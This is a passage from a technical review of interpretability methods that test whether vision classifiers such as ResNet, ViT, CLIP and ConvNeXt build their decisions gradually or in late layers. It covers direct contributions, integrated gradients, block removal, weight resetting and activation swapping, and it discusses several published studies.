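The first two networks are equally gradual, but the second reaches its decision earlier. The third clearly consolidates its decision late. The fourth has shares of 0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, whose squares add up to 1.56. This implies that the decision came from fewer than one layer, which is impossible, so the result is meaningless. Negative contributions can also make the centre of mass meaningless. For example, contributions of −5, 0, 0 and 6 put it at block 19 of a four-block network.

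Positive and negative contributions therefore need separate summaries. In the fourth network, the positive contributions (6 and 10) have a centre of 2.9 and an effective number of 1.88, while the negative ones have a centre of 2.3 and an effective number of 1.8. The summaries should also be accompanied by the net total divided by the sum of all absolute values, which is 10/22 here. A low ratio means that blocks mostly cancel one another, which a plot of the net margin would not show.

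Dividing both summaries by the number of blocks makes it possible to compare networks with different block counts. The summaries should also be calculated for each picture before averaging. If one picture gets its whole margin from block 3 and another from block 9, the averaged profile splits the margin between the two blocks, which is true of neither picture.

### Late attention in CLIP

Published studies usually report the accuracy that remains after they replace some of the contributions with averages. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for three ViTs trained as part of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. To choose an ImageNet class, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of short texts that name each class. These text vectors take the place of the weights in an ImageNet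 head, which CLIP doesn't have.

Researchers split the final CLS token into a term from each attention step and each MLP, then replaced chosen terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation pictures. Later blocks still received the original outputs. A block might add 2 to the "red fox" score for every picture, which affects the score but gives no information about what the picture shows. Replacing a term with its average instead of zero preserves this constant.

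| Model | Blocks | Accuracy (%) | Points lost when all MLP terms are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 70.22 | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 75.25 | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 77.95 | 1.65 |

The direct contributions of the MLPs therefore matter little. Averaging the attention terms of all layers except the last four also had little effect, but averaging those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. Four layers are a third of ViT-B/16, a sixth of ViT-L/14 and an eighth of ViT-H/14. The larger and more accurate CLIP models thus receive their direct evidence later relative to their depth. The conjecture would suggest the opposite if "more advanced" meant bigger or more accurate.

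The small role of the MLPs in CLIP doesn't necessarily contradict Vilas and colleagues' finding that MLPs make strong late updates towards the class. That study examined all the tokens in ViTs trained to classify, and its score included any constant part of an update. The CLIP result covers only the part of the CLS token that varies between pictures.

### One architecture, different profiles

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to six models that varied more in training and design. They replaced each layer's direct contributions with their averages, one layer after another from the output backward, and recorded ImageNet accuracy after each replacement.

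| Model | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with class labels |
| DINO | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, self-supervised |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | captioned pictures from LAION-2B |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B/14 | LVD-142M, self-supervised |
| Swin Base | transformer with stages | ImageNet, with class labels |
| MaxViT Small | convolutions and attention, with stages | ImageNet, with class labels |

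For CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell quickly to zero once the last few layers' contributions were removed. For the four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined more gradually and reached zero only after the contributions of more than half the layers were removed. The first few layers contributed little in every model. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet encode useful features redundantly across layers.

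DeiT, DINO and CLIP share the ViT-B/16 design, but DeiT and DINO declined gradually while CLIP declined abruptly. Architecture can't explain that difference, and neither can class labels, since DINO was trained without them and still declined gradually, as DeiT did. The training images are the more likely cause, although the training objectives also differ.

A gradual decline in accuracy is also weaker evidence for gradual assembly than it seems, because it shows that earlier blocks already favour the right class but not by how much. In the invented network with contributions of 0, 0, 1 and 9, the last block supplies nine tenths of the margin, yet deleting its term still leaves a margin of 1 and the right answer.

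MaxViT appeared the most redundant, as removing the contributions of its last four layers hardly affected its accuracy. It also has many more layers than DeiT, so four layers are a smaller fraction of it. The study includes no ResNet or ConvNeXt, so it can't show whether the gradual decline is specific to transformers.

### A transformer designed for an exact split

Ordinary ViTs make the direct contributions hard to relate to the picture because attention mixes the patches in every block. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, removed this mixing. In their Hindered Transformer (HiT), each block follows two rules:

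CLS_{l+1} = CLS_l + Attention(CLS_l, patches_l)

patches_{l+1} = patches_l + MLP(patches_l).

Because the patch tokens never attend to one another and the CLS token never passes through an MLP, the CLS token's final value is a sum with one term for each patch at each layer. The class weights turn each term into part of the class score.

Summing block outputs is not enough to produce gradual assembly, because HiT does this and its final layers still contributed most of the class score on the four datasets that Jeanneret and colleagues plotted. They checked the result on ImageNet by removing one layer at a time, keeping only one layer, and removing or adding layers cumulatively. The effects on accuracy agreed with the calculated contributions.

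HiT may exaggerate the pattern because its standard version averages neighbouring tokens in 2 × 2 groups as depth increases. An early token covers one small patch of the picture, which is rarely enough to identify a fox, and only late tokens cover larger areas. The restrictions also lower accuracy. The base-size HiT classifies 75.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B and 83.6% for DeiT3-B, which uses a newer training recipe. HiT therefore shows that an additive design does not guarantee a gradual decision, but it provides little evidence about how stronger ViTs behave.

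### Early layers that act through later ones

The main objection to direct contributions is that an early layer may matter only because later layers use its output. Suppose an early block writes 2 into a channel. The head multiplies this by 0.5 and adds 1 to the margin. A later block also reads the channel, multiplies the 2 by 4, and adds 8 to the margin. The direct contributions are 1 and 8, so the later block appears to supply 89% of the margin. But if the early block had written 0, the margin would have been 0 instead of 9.

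A layer's direct contribution shows when evidence reaches the output, which may be long after the network extracted it. In HiT, an extreme case, the MLPs do all the processing of the patches but never change the CLS token, so their direct contribution is exactly zero in every layer. The attention heads in CLIP's ViT-L/14 are a less artificial example. Gandelsman and colleagues used text to label what each late head contributes, and found one for colours in layer 22 and one for textures in layer 23, the last of the 24 layers (counting from 0). But colour is in the pixels from the start, and it was the most common label for neurons in the first block of the ViTs that Dorszewski and colleagues examined.

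The next step is to follow contributions through one later layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced each MLP neuron through all later attention heads to the output. For neuron n in layer l, this second-order effect is

φ_n = Σ p_i · a_i · P W w_n,

summed over the tokens i and over every head in the later layers. The neuron has activation p_i at token i and writes in the direction w_n. The head gives token i an attention weight a_i for the CLS token and transforms its content with the matrix W, and P converts the result into CLIP's output space.

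In a ViT-B/32, replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. This is a much larger drop than the 1 to 3 points that the direct terms of all MLPs together accounted for in the earlier study, though the models differ. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations themselves inside the running network, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, which they attribute to later layers compensating for the loss.

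The second-order effects were still largest in late layers, 8 to 10 of the twelve. The attention layers with the largest direct contributions were 9 to 11, so following one more link moved the important layers back by only about one block. But the formula leaves out paths that pass through a later MLP or through several attention layers in turn, and an edge detector in the first block would probably need such a path to affect the class.

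Even when every path is traced, the result depends on which block on each path gets the credit. In the example with contributions of 1 and 8, both paths begin at the early block. Crediting the last block on each path gives the early block 1 and the later block 8, while crediting the first block gives them 9 and 0. In a real network, all information about the picture enters at the input, so crediting the start of each path would make every decision appear to form early, in VGG-16 as much as in ConvNeXt. Path-based attribution is therefore most useful for identifying the steps between the start and end of a path.

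### The steps behind "Granny Smith"

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* follows a ViT-B/16 through such steps. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the representation after each layer. This is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features, many of which people can name. It then estimates how much an earlier feature u affects the class score m through a later feature d:

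I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Starting from the last layer, it keeps the few most important features, then the features one layer earlier that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the selected features in layers 0 to 5 responded mainly to green. Detectors for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and detectors for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responded only to Granny Smiths combined colour and shape, and it remained dominant up to the output. This looks more like gradual assembly than any profile of direct contributions does. The early layers detect green, but green alone is also evidence for limes and frogs, and a feature specific to the class appears only in the last quarter of the network.

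On 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the selected features recovered an average of 94% of the supervised ViT's class score across different numbers of features, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. Editing the features gave further evidence that they affect the network's decisions. For the class "freight car", the method found a graffiti feature in layer 9 that fed the freight-car feature in layer 10. Removing spurious features like this one made the ViT better at distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve for this task, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

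The method can't measure how evenly the layers contribute, because it selects the same number of features at every layer. A layer that hardly affects the class still gets three features in the apple's diagram. The result also describes features present in the representation, which a block may have passed on from earlier layers rather than created.

### Which layers feed the last MLP

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, assigned an amount to each earlier layer. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for a network's MLPs. It converts the input of each MLP into sparse features, then predicts the output of the MLP in layer j as a sum of terms c_{i→j} from layer j and the layers before it. If ŷ_j is the predicted output, the share of layer i is

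share = (c_{i→j} · ŷ_j) / |ŷ_j|².

The terms (3, 0) and (0, 4) add up to the prediction (3, 4), and their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. The shares add up to 1, and a term that points against the prediction has a negative share.

In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the shares for patch tokens came mostly from the same layer as the MLP. The shares for the CLS token were spread across the network's layers, and several early layers had shares at least as large as the last layer's. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final CLS representation gathers information from many layers and doesn't emerge mainly from the last MLP.

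They tested the shares on ViT-B/32 by altering the prediction for the last MLP. On 100 ImageNet classes, removing the layer with the largest share for each picture lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares gave 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.0%. A few layers can be enough for each picture even though the average shares are spread across many layers, because the layers are ranked separately for each picture and different pictures can depend on different ones.

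This looks like the best evidence for early contributions in a ViT, but it concerns a small part of the score. The shares divide the output of the last MLP and exclude the attention terms, which supply most of the direct evidence in CLIP. How the transcoder assigns credit to each layer also depends partly on how it was trained. Residual connections carry the same information through many layers, so the transcoder can often predict an MLP's output from an early or a late copy, and a good prediction doesn't show which copy the original MLP used.

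### Integrated gradients in ResNet-50

Gradients can follow all paths at once and don't require a sum of block outputs, so they also work in ResNet-50's early stages and in VGG-16. Multiplying an activation by the gradient of the score is the simplest version, but it fails where the score has stopped responding. Suppose the score is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the product is zero, although a is responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a baseline a′ to the actual activation:

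IG_j = (a_j − a′_j) × average of ∂z/∂a_j between a′ and a.

From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct value.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied integrated gradients to selected blocks of ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten steps along each path and the highest logit as the score. At any layer, the units' contributions add up to the score minus its value at the baseline. Because of this property, called completeness, the total is the same at every depth. Integrated gradients therefore show how the score is divided among a layer's units, but the layer totals can't show how much each layer added.

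Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and increasingly so in later layers. Their index uses the sum of the sizes divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring that ratio gives the effective number described earlier, but counted over channels instead of layers.

In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the score in some parts of the picture tended to strongly lower it in others. The two effects were much less correlated in later layers, where each channel acted more in one direction, either raising or lowering the score. If an early channel adds 8 in one place and subtracts 7 in another, its net contribution is 1, so a profile of net values would make it appear to have almost no effect.

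Melander and colleagues also looked for groups of channels that contribute together. In intermediate layers, these groups matched ImageNet classes better than groups based on activations did. Some of this match reflects what the later layers do, so it does not by itself show that ResNet-50 starts deciding well before its last stage. The contributions are calculated from the gradient of the logit for the class the network finally chose, which is the "red fox" logit for a red fox and the "teapot" logit for a teapot. Small differences between two pictures' activations at a layer can therefore become large differences in their contributions.

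## Which layers the decision depends on

Direct contributions and gradients divide up a score that the network has already computed. To find out which layers that score depends on, an investigator has to change a layer and run the rest of the network again. Causal dependence is the change in output that results. Researchers mostly intervene in one of three ways:

- Removal deletes a block's computation, so that x_{l+1} = x_l instead of x_l + f_l(x_l).
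- Resetting keeps the block but gives it random weights, often the ones it had before training.
- Swapping keeps all the weights and replaces some activations with those of another picture.

Removing a block tests whether the network can work without what that block adds. Resetting a block to random weights tests whether the network needs what the block learned, because the block still transforms its input. Swapping tests whether information about the particular picture matters at that point in the network.

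### Why every network needs its early layers

All information about a picture passes through the first layers, so every classifier depends on them in some sense. Suppose h_l(x) is everything that layer l passes on for picture x, and G_l is the rest of the network, so that the logits are G_l(h_l(x)). If an investigator replaces h_l(x) with h_l(x′), the logits become

G_l(h_l(x′)) = z(x′),

which are exactly the logits of the second picture. This happens at every depth, so a complete swap can't show when a decision forms. A swap is informative only if it replaces part of the representation, such as one token, or the signs of the activations in Yıldırım's experiment.

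Early layers also detect features that help identify every class. An edge detector helps a network recognise red foxes, kit foxes and teapots, and removing it would harm all three. The conjecture concerns only where the network uses class-specific information, such as whether an early layer registers the red fox's black legs and whether the output uses this to rule out a kit fox.

General dependence on early layers can even be a misleading measure of how gradually a network builds its decisions. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) dropped some of the features entering successive parts of several networks. Dropping them early significantly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 but not of the vision transformers. Taken at face value, this suggests that ResNet-50, the older design, relies more on early layers, but the paper warns that comparing the values across such different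 architectures has little meaning.

### Removing blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted one layer or block at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels in every layer, so that the remaining layers still fitted together after a deletion. Deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance. The other was a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks. Deleting a block made no noticeable difference, except at the start of a new stage, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer ResNet for ImageNet behaved similarly, although deleting the first block of a stage had a larger effect.

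Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. A signal can pass through each residual block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting any layer of a VGG breaks its only path. Deleting ten of the ResNet's 54 blocks left 2⁴⁴ of 2⁵⁴ paths, about a thousandth, but raised the error only to about 20%, compared with roughly 6% for an intact network of this design. The error also rose smoothly when they shuffled the order of the blocks.

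This result is consistent with gradual assembly in residual networks, because deleting a block that supplied the whole decision would have been disastrous. It is also consistent with a good deal of concentration, because, as with deleted direct contributions, the right answer can survive the loss of a block that supplied much of the margin. The VGG's collapse does not show late consolidation, since it was equally complete at every depth.

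*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found that removing any single block except the first from a vision transformer (ViT) also caused no substantial loss of accuracy. The ViTs were pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or about 300 million images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The researchers then removed random sets of blocks, always keeping the first, and tested 25 sets for each number of blocks. Accuracy declined gradually, and it declined faster in smaller models and in models with more pre-training data. Greater size and more data both tend to make a ViT stronger, but size increased its tolerance of removal while data reduced it, so this tolerance is a poor sign of how advanced a network is.

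Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, took newer models, removed the blocks whose output was most similar to their input, and tested the networks on ImageNet without retraining.

| Model | Blocks | Intact accuracy (%) | Effect of removing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 80.3 | one block costs 7 points; four leave 3.3% accuracy |
| DeiT-B/16 | 12 | 81.8 | withstands about twice as many removals as ViT-B/16 |
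| SwinV2-Base | 24 | 84.7 | accuracy declines after a few blocks |
| DINOv2-giant | 40 | 86.5 | keeps 98.4% of its accuracy without ten blocks |

ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training. The loss of 7 points from one block seems large compared with the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. This may be partly because of how Viespoli and Nanni chose the blocks. Their similarity score averages over the 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16, so a block that changes the CLS token but not the patch tokens looks almost redundant. Late blocks mainly do this, according to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and the classification head uses only the CLS token.

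### When removal misleads

Removing a block can make it look essential even when it carries no information about the picture. Suppose a block adds 5 to a channel for every picture, other blocks add evidence e to the same channel, and a later layer computes ReLU(channel − 5). With the block in place, the result is e, as long as e is positive. Without it, the result is ReLU(e − 5), which is zero for any e up to 5. Removing the block erases evidence from the other blocks because the later layer receives inputs unlike any it received in training. Replacing the block's output with its average over many pictures would avoid this error.

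DINOv2-giant may show the same problem. Viespoli and Nanni found that it kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten whole blocks, but only 83.7% without ten attention steps and 89.5% without ten MLPs. One explanation is that an MLP works badly without the attention output it was trained with, so removing both does less harm than removing one. The results are not directly comparable, because each test ranked its own candidates for removal and may have removed parts of different blocks.

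Training a new linear head on each pruned network made all the models much more tolerant of removal. On twelve other datasets, DINOv2-giant kept a median of 98.0% of its accuracy after losing 40 of its 80 attention steps and MLPs. Much of the information evidently survived pruning. But the new head's accuracy measures what a classifier can still extract from the pruned network, while the conjecture is about the decision the original network makes.

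The opposite error, underestimating a layer's importance, occurs when later layers compensate for its removal. Suppose a later layer outputs the larger of two signals, each from a different earlier block, and an image of a red fox makes both signals equal to 3. Removing either block leaves the output at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing one block at a time would therefore give each an importance of zero. Gandelsman and colleagues suspected this general kind of compensation in CLIP.

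When a block is deleted, unfamiliar inputs to later layers inflate its measured importance, while compensation by those layers reduces it, so the measurement can be too high or too low. The balance between these two errors may also differ between architectures. A VGG has no path around a deleted layer, so the unfamiliar inputs have their full effect and later layers have little chance to compensate.

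### Resetting layers

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer or block at a time in trained networks, without retraining the others. They either restored the random weights it had before training or drew new random ones. They called a part "critical" if resetting it destroyed performance and "ambient" if resetting it made little difference.

In a small dense network trained on handwritten digits, restoring a layer's starting weights seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer, while giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The later layers had apparently learned little that the network needed, but the rest of the network had adapted to their particular starting weights. A network can therefore need a layer even if that layer learned nothing about the classes during training.

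In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were also critical, while the late ones could be reset to their starting weights with little effect on accuracy. By this test, VGG, a plain architecture, relied most on what its early layers had learned, which counts against the idea that basic networks depend mainly on their late layers. However, CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and Zhang and colleagues found that harder tasks make more layers critical. In ResNets, the critical blocks were spread through the network and tended to be the first in each stage, where the skip connection does not carry the input past the block unchanged.

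Resetting one block at a time can also understate how much a ResNet depends on its blocks together. In a ResNet-152, resetting a single block after the first in its stage raised the ImageNet error from 31.7% to 32.4% on average. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network without any of these later blocks, the error was 41.5%, nearly ten points higher than the full network's. The errors are all high because these networks were trained without weight decay or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

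Training can also determine which layers are critical. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared 50 networks with exactly the same ResNet-50 architecture and the same training pictures, those of ImageNet-1k, apart from a negligible amount of extra data for some augmentations. The networks differed in augmentation, objective, training schedule and other settings. The researchers gave one convolutional or dense layer new random weights at a time, left the batch normalisation alone, and compared the class probabilities before (p) and after (p′):

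criticality = average of 1 − (p · p′) / (|p| |p′|).

With two classes, a change in the predicted probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a value of 0.11, although the predicted class stays the same. The measure thus captures a loss of confidence that accuracy does not reflect. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.78. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged the measure over 10,000 validation images and three random draws.

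| Training method | Change in criticality |
|---|---|
| Improved supervised recipes | higher in early layers, lower in deeper ones |
| Self-supervision (DINO, MoCo v3, SwAV) | slightly higher in early layers; many layers in the last three stages hardly matter |
| Adversarial training | higher in stages 1 and 2, slightly higher in stage 3, about the same or lower in stage 4 |
| Stronger augmentation | usually a small rise on average, including in some of the deepest layers |

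Adversarial training uses pictures altered to fool the network. According to the abstract, it has the opposite effect to improved recipes and self-supervision, but in the detailed results it also made early layers more critical. The difference is in how much of the network matters overall. Average criticality grew with the strength of the attack, while improved recipes and most self-supervised methods left deeper layers underused.

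The first convolution and the classifier head were critical in all 50 networks, but no layer was dispensable in all of them. For example, one convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but its criticality was 95% in a network trained with PixMix, an augmentation method.

These results seriously weaken the evidence that newer architectures depend more on early layers. ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015, acquires the same tendency when trained with a newer recipe, and its accuracy rises from 76% to as much as 80%. Yet accuracy had little relation to average criticality across the networks, with a rank correlation of −0.46, and only −0.17 without the adversarially trained ones. Gavrikov and colleagues left ConvNeXt and vision transformers to future work, so we can't tell from their study whether architecture has an effect of its own.

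Resetting a layer also can't separate class-specific information from general features, because random weights in an early convolution damage the detection of edges and textures for every class. The improved recipes may simply make a network rely more on texture, which Gavrikov and colleagues mention as a known property of these models.

### Information that is present but unused

Swapping comes closer to the question of class-specific information, and its results often disagree with those of linear probes, which show only that a class is readable, or decodable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions in a representation, and that their success doesn't show which direction the network uses, if any. Its proposed remedy is to change only the part of the representation aligned with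 a concept c and check whether the output changes:

p(y | do(h_∥c := h̃)) ≠ p(y).

Here h_∥c is the aligned part, h̃ is its replacement, and "do" marks a change the investigator makes.

In the 2026 lab note *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used*, shuffling early CLS tokens did little harm to any of the five vision transformers, although probes could read class information from those tokens. The result is stronger evidence for some models than for others because their classification heads take different inputs.

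| Model | Training | Input to the head |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | CLS token |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled | ImageNet-1k, imitating a convolutional network | CLS token averaged with a distillation token |
| BEiT-B/16 | reconstructing hidden patches, then ImageNet-22k labels | CLS token, depending on the settings |
| DINOv2-Base | self-supervised | CLS token joined to the average image token |
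| CLIP ViT-B/32 | captioned pictures | average image token |

CLIP's head did not use the CLS token in this set-up, so shuffling the token could not affect its accuracy. For DeiT and DINOv2, a control switched off the head's other inputs. Shuffling in the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance in every model except CLIP, which confirms that the shuffle removed the information.

The shuffling experiment shows that early evidence in the CLS token is too weak to decide the answer, which agrees with the small direct contributions of early layers in CLIP. The lab note's conclusion that the networks never use the early label information is slightly too strong, because accuracy can miss a small influence. A shuffled token carries another picture's class evidence, which the residual connection passes on to the end of the network. Suppose a teapot's early CLS token is swapped into a picture of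 a red fox and adds 1 to the score for "teapot", while later blocks add 10 to the score for "red fox". The network still answers "red fox", but with a smaller margin. Recording the margin after each shuffle would show whether the influence is zero.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a model's tokens and what affects its output. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it made no errors. They took a picture with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B, and moved single tokens from one to the other at each of the twelve layers. They also used probes to measure how well the total count could be decoded from each kind of token.

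| Token | Layers | Count readable by a probe | Swap changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | middle | weakly | yes |
| Shape | final | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS | middle | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS | final | over 90% accuracy | yes |

Moving shape B's token changed the count only in early layers, as expected if those layers still process each patch separately. Surprisingly, moving the token for shape A, which appears in both pictures, from the two-shape picture to the one-shape picture in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the picture. That information was imprecise, because in another test a token from a three-shape picture raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

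The claim that the middle-layer shape tokens are only weakly decodable is less certain than the other findings. Each probe had 768 inputs but only 750 training pictures, too few for a low score to be strong evidence. The high accuracies don't have this problem, because Huang and Chang measured them on pictures the probes had not seen. Counting also differs from naming an object, since no single patch can show the total.

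### Whether the image tokens carry the class

Supporters of gradual assembly can reasonably reply that the decision may build up in the image tokens, which the lab note's shuffling experiment left in place, and reach the CLS token only at the end. Huang and Chang's middle-layer shape tokens are an example, and Vilas and colleagues found that image tokens build up class evidence by exchanging information with one another.

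Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the exchange of information between patches in a ViT-B/16 by blocking attention between them while still allowing attention to and from the CLS token. Blocking it in the first blocks lowered accuracy significantly, but blocking it in the last blocks had relatively little effect. Much of the necessary exchange between patches therefore happens early. It might combine features specific to one class, such as a fox, or only join edges into outlines that are useful for any class.

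The simplest check is to shuffle the image tokens between pictures at a chosen depth and leave the CLS tokens in place. Shuffling them before the first block would make the prediction follow the new image tokens, because they hold everything specific to the picture. At some later depth, the original prediction would survive the shuffle because the CLS token would already have collected the information it needs. The test would find that depth, but not the depth at which the image tokens began to favour a class.

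A narrower swap could date that point. Using training pictures, an investigator finds the direction u along which the average image token of red foxes differs most from that of kit foxes at a given block. The swap then changes every image token h of a red fox picture only along u:

h′ = h + (u · k − u · r) u,

where r and k are the average image tokens of this red fox and of a kit fox picture. If u · r is 2 and u · k is −1, each token moves by −3 along u and keeps everything else. The result is the fall in the red fox's margin over the kit fox, compared with the fall from equally large changes along random directions. A clear difference at block 3 would mean that the network already uses something there that separates the two species. The same swap before the first block supplies a baseline, since average colour alone may distinguish them a little.

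A swap may have no effect only because the investigator chose the wrong direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts pictures. The direction with the strongest effect on the model's output distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. An investigator who chose directions by probe accuracy would have missed the most influential one, so in the fox test, the investigator should try several directions at each block before ruling that block out.

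## What "more advanced" means and what else varies with it

Testing the conjecture with depth profiles requires ranking the networks from basic to advanced. "More advanced" can mean newer, more accurate, larger, from a different family, or trained with a better recipe. These five criteria often produce different rankings, so the choice among them can determine whether a study supports the conjecture. Networks from different families also differ in width, resolution and other properties that can shift a depth profile even when the decision forms in the same way.

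### Five rankings of the same networks

PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50. The older set classifies 76.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly, and the newer one 80.9%. Both have the same architecture, size and design date, so the difference comes from training. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* reports a gain of over 4.7 points from the new training recipe.

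With the newer weights, ResNet-50 is more accurate than some more recent or deeper designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, lists 79.8% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer from 2021. MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary*, a list of published models, gives 78.3% for SE-ResNet-101, a deeper ResNet with an added step that reweights the channels.

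| Less accurate network | More accurate network | Where the less accurate one ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16: 138M parameters, 71.6% | ResNet-50, older weights: 26M, 76.1% | size |
| DeiT-S: 22M, 79.8% | ResNet-50, newer weights: 26M, 80.9% | date and family |
| SE-ResNet-101: 49M, 78.3% | ResNet-50, newer weights: 26M, 80.9% | date and size |
| SE-ResNet-101: 49M, 78.3% | Swin-T, a transformer with stages: 28M, 81.2% | size |
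| ResNet-152 at four times the usual width: 937M, 85.4% | ConvNeXt-S: 50M, 85.8% | size |

In the last pair, the larger network, the wide ResNet, is slightly less accurate than the other, although it needs about 33 times as much computation per picture, partly because it takes larger pictures. Both networks were trained first on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million pictures in 21,841 classes, and then on ordinary ImageNet.

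An architecture's accuracy also depends on how it is trained. ConvNeXt-B scores 83.8% after training on ImageNet-1K with 224-pixel images, and 85.1% after further training on 384-pixel images. If it is first trained on ImageNet-22K, the 384-pixel score rises to 86.8%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place the same architecture at three different levels.

The conjecture is about architectures, so the most relevant ranking compares designs with training kept as equal as possible. Even then, transformers and convolutional networks have no natural order. For example, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, is newer than the transformer Swin and slightly more accurate at similar sizes.

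### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Liu and colleagues developed ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 one step at a time. They changed the training first, extending it from 90 to 300 epochs (passes through the training pictures), using a different optimiser, and adding stronger augmentation and regularisation. They then kept this training recipe fixed while they changed the architecture.

| Network after each change | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Computation (GFLOPs) |
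|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original recipe | 76.13 | 4.09 |
| New training recipe | 78.82 | 4.09 |
| Blocks per stage: 3, 3, 9, 3 instead of 3, 4, 6, 3 | 79.36 | 4.53 |
| Opening layer of separate 4 × 4 squares | 79.51 | 4.42 |
| Spatial convolutions that treat each channel separately | 78.28 | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50 | 5.27 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.64 | 4.64 |
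| Spatial convolution at the start of the block | 79.92 | 4.07 |
| 7 × 7 convolutions instead of 3 × 3 | 80.57 | 4.15 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 80.62 | 4.15 |
| One activation function per block | 81.27 | 4.15 |
| One normalisation per block | 81.41 | 4.15 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.47 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution (ConvNeXt-T) | 81.97 | 4.49 |

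The training recipe accounts for 2.69 of the 5.84 points between the first row and the last, or 46% of the gain. On the larger path from ResNet-200 to ConvNeXt-B, it accounts for 2.94 of 5.40 points, or 54%. So a study that compares an original ResNet-50 with a published ConvNeXt-T is comparing training recipes almost as much as architectures.

The effect of each step depends on the steps before and after it. Using a separate convolution for each channel lowered accuracy by 1.2 points but cut the computation nearly in half, which let Liu and colleagues add more channels and gain 2.2 points.

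The step to one activation function per block is what makes ConvNeXt's sum of block outputs exact within a stage, but it does not necessarily make the blocks' contributions more even. The table lists only accuracy, and a change that raises accuracy may leave the depth profile unchanged.

### A shared recipe can still favour one design

Giving every network the same recipe seems the obvious way to isolate architecture. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, explain why this isn't enough. They write a model's accuracy as

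accuracy = f(A, T, N),

where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the noise in the measurement. The recipe that maximises f for one architecture need not maximise it for another. A recipe developed for transformers therefore gives them an advantage, even when the ResNet gets exactly the same treatment.

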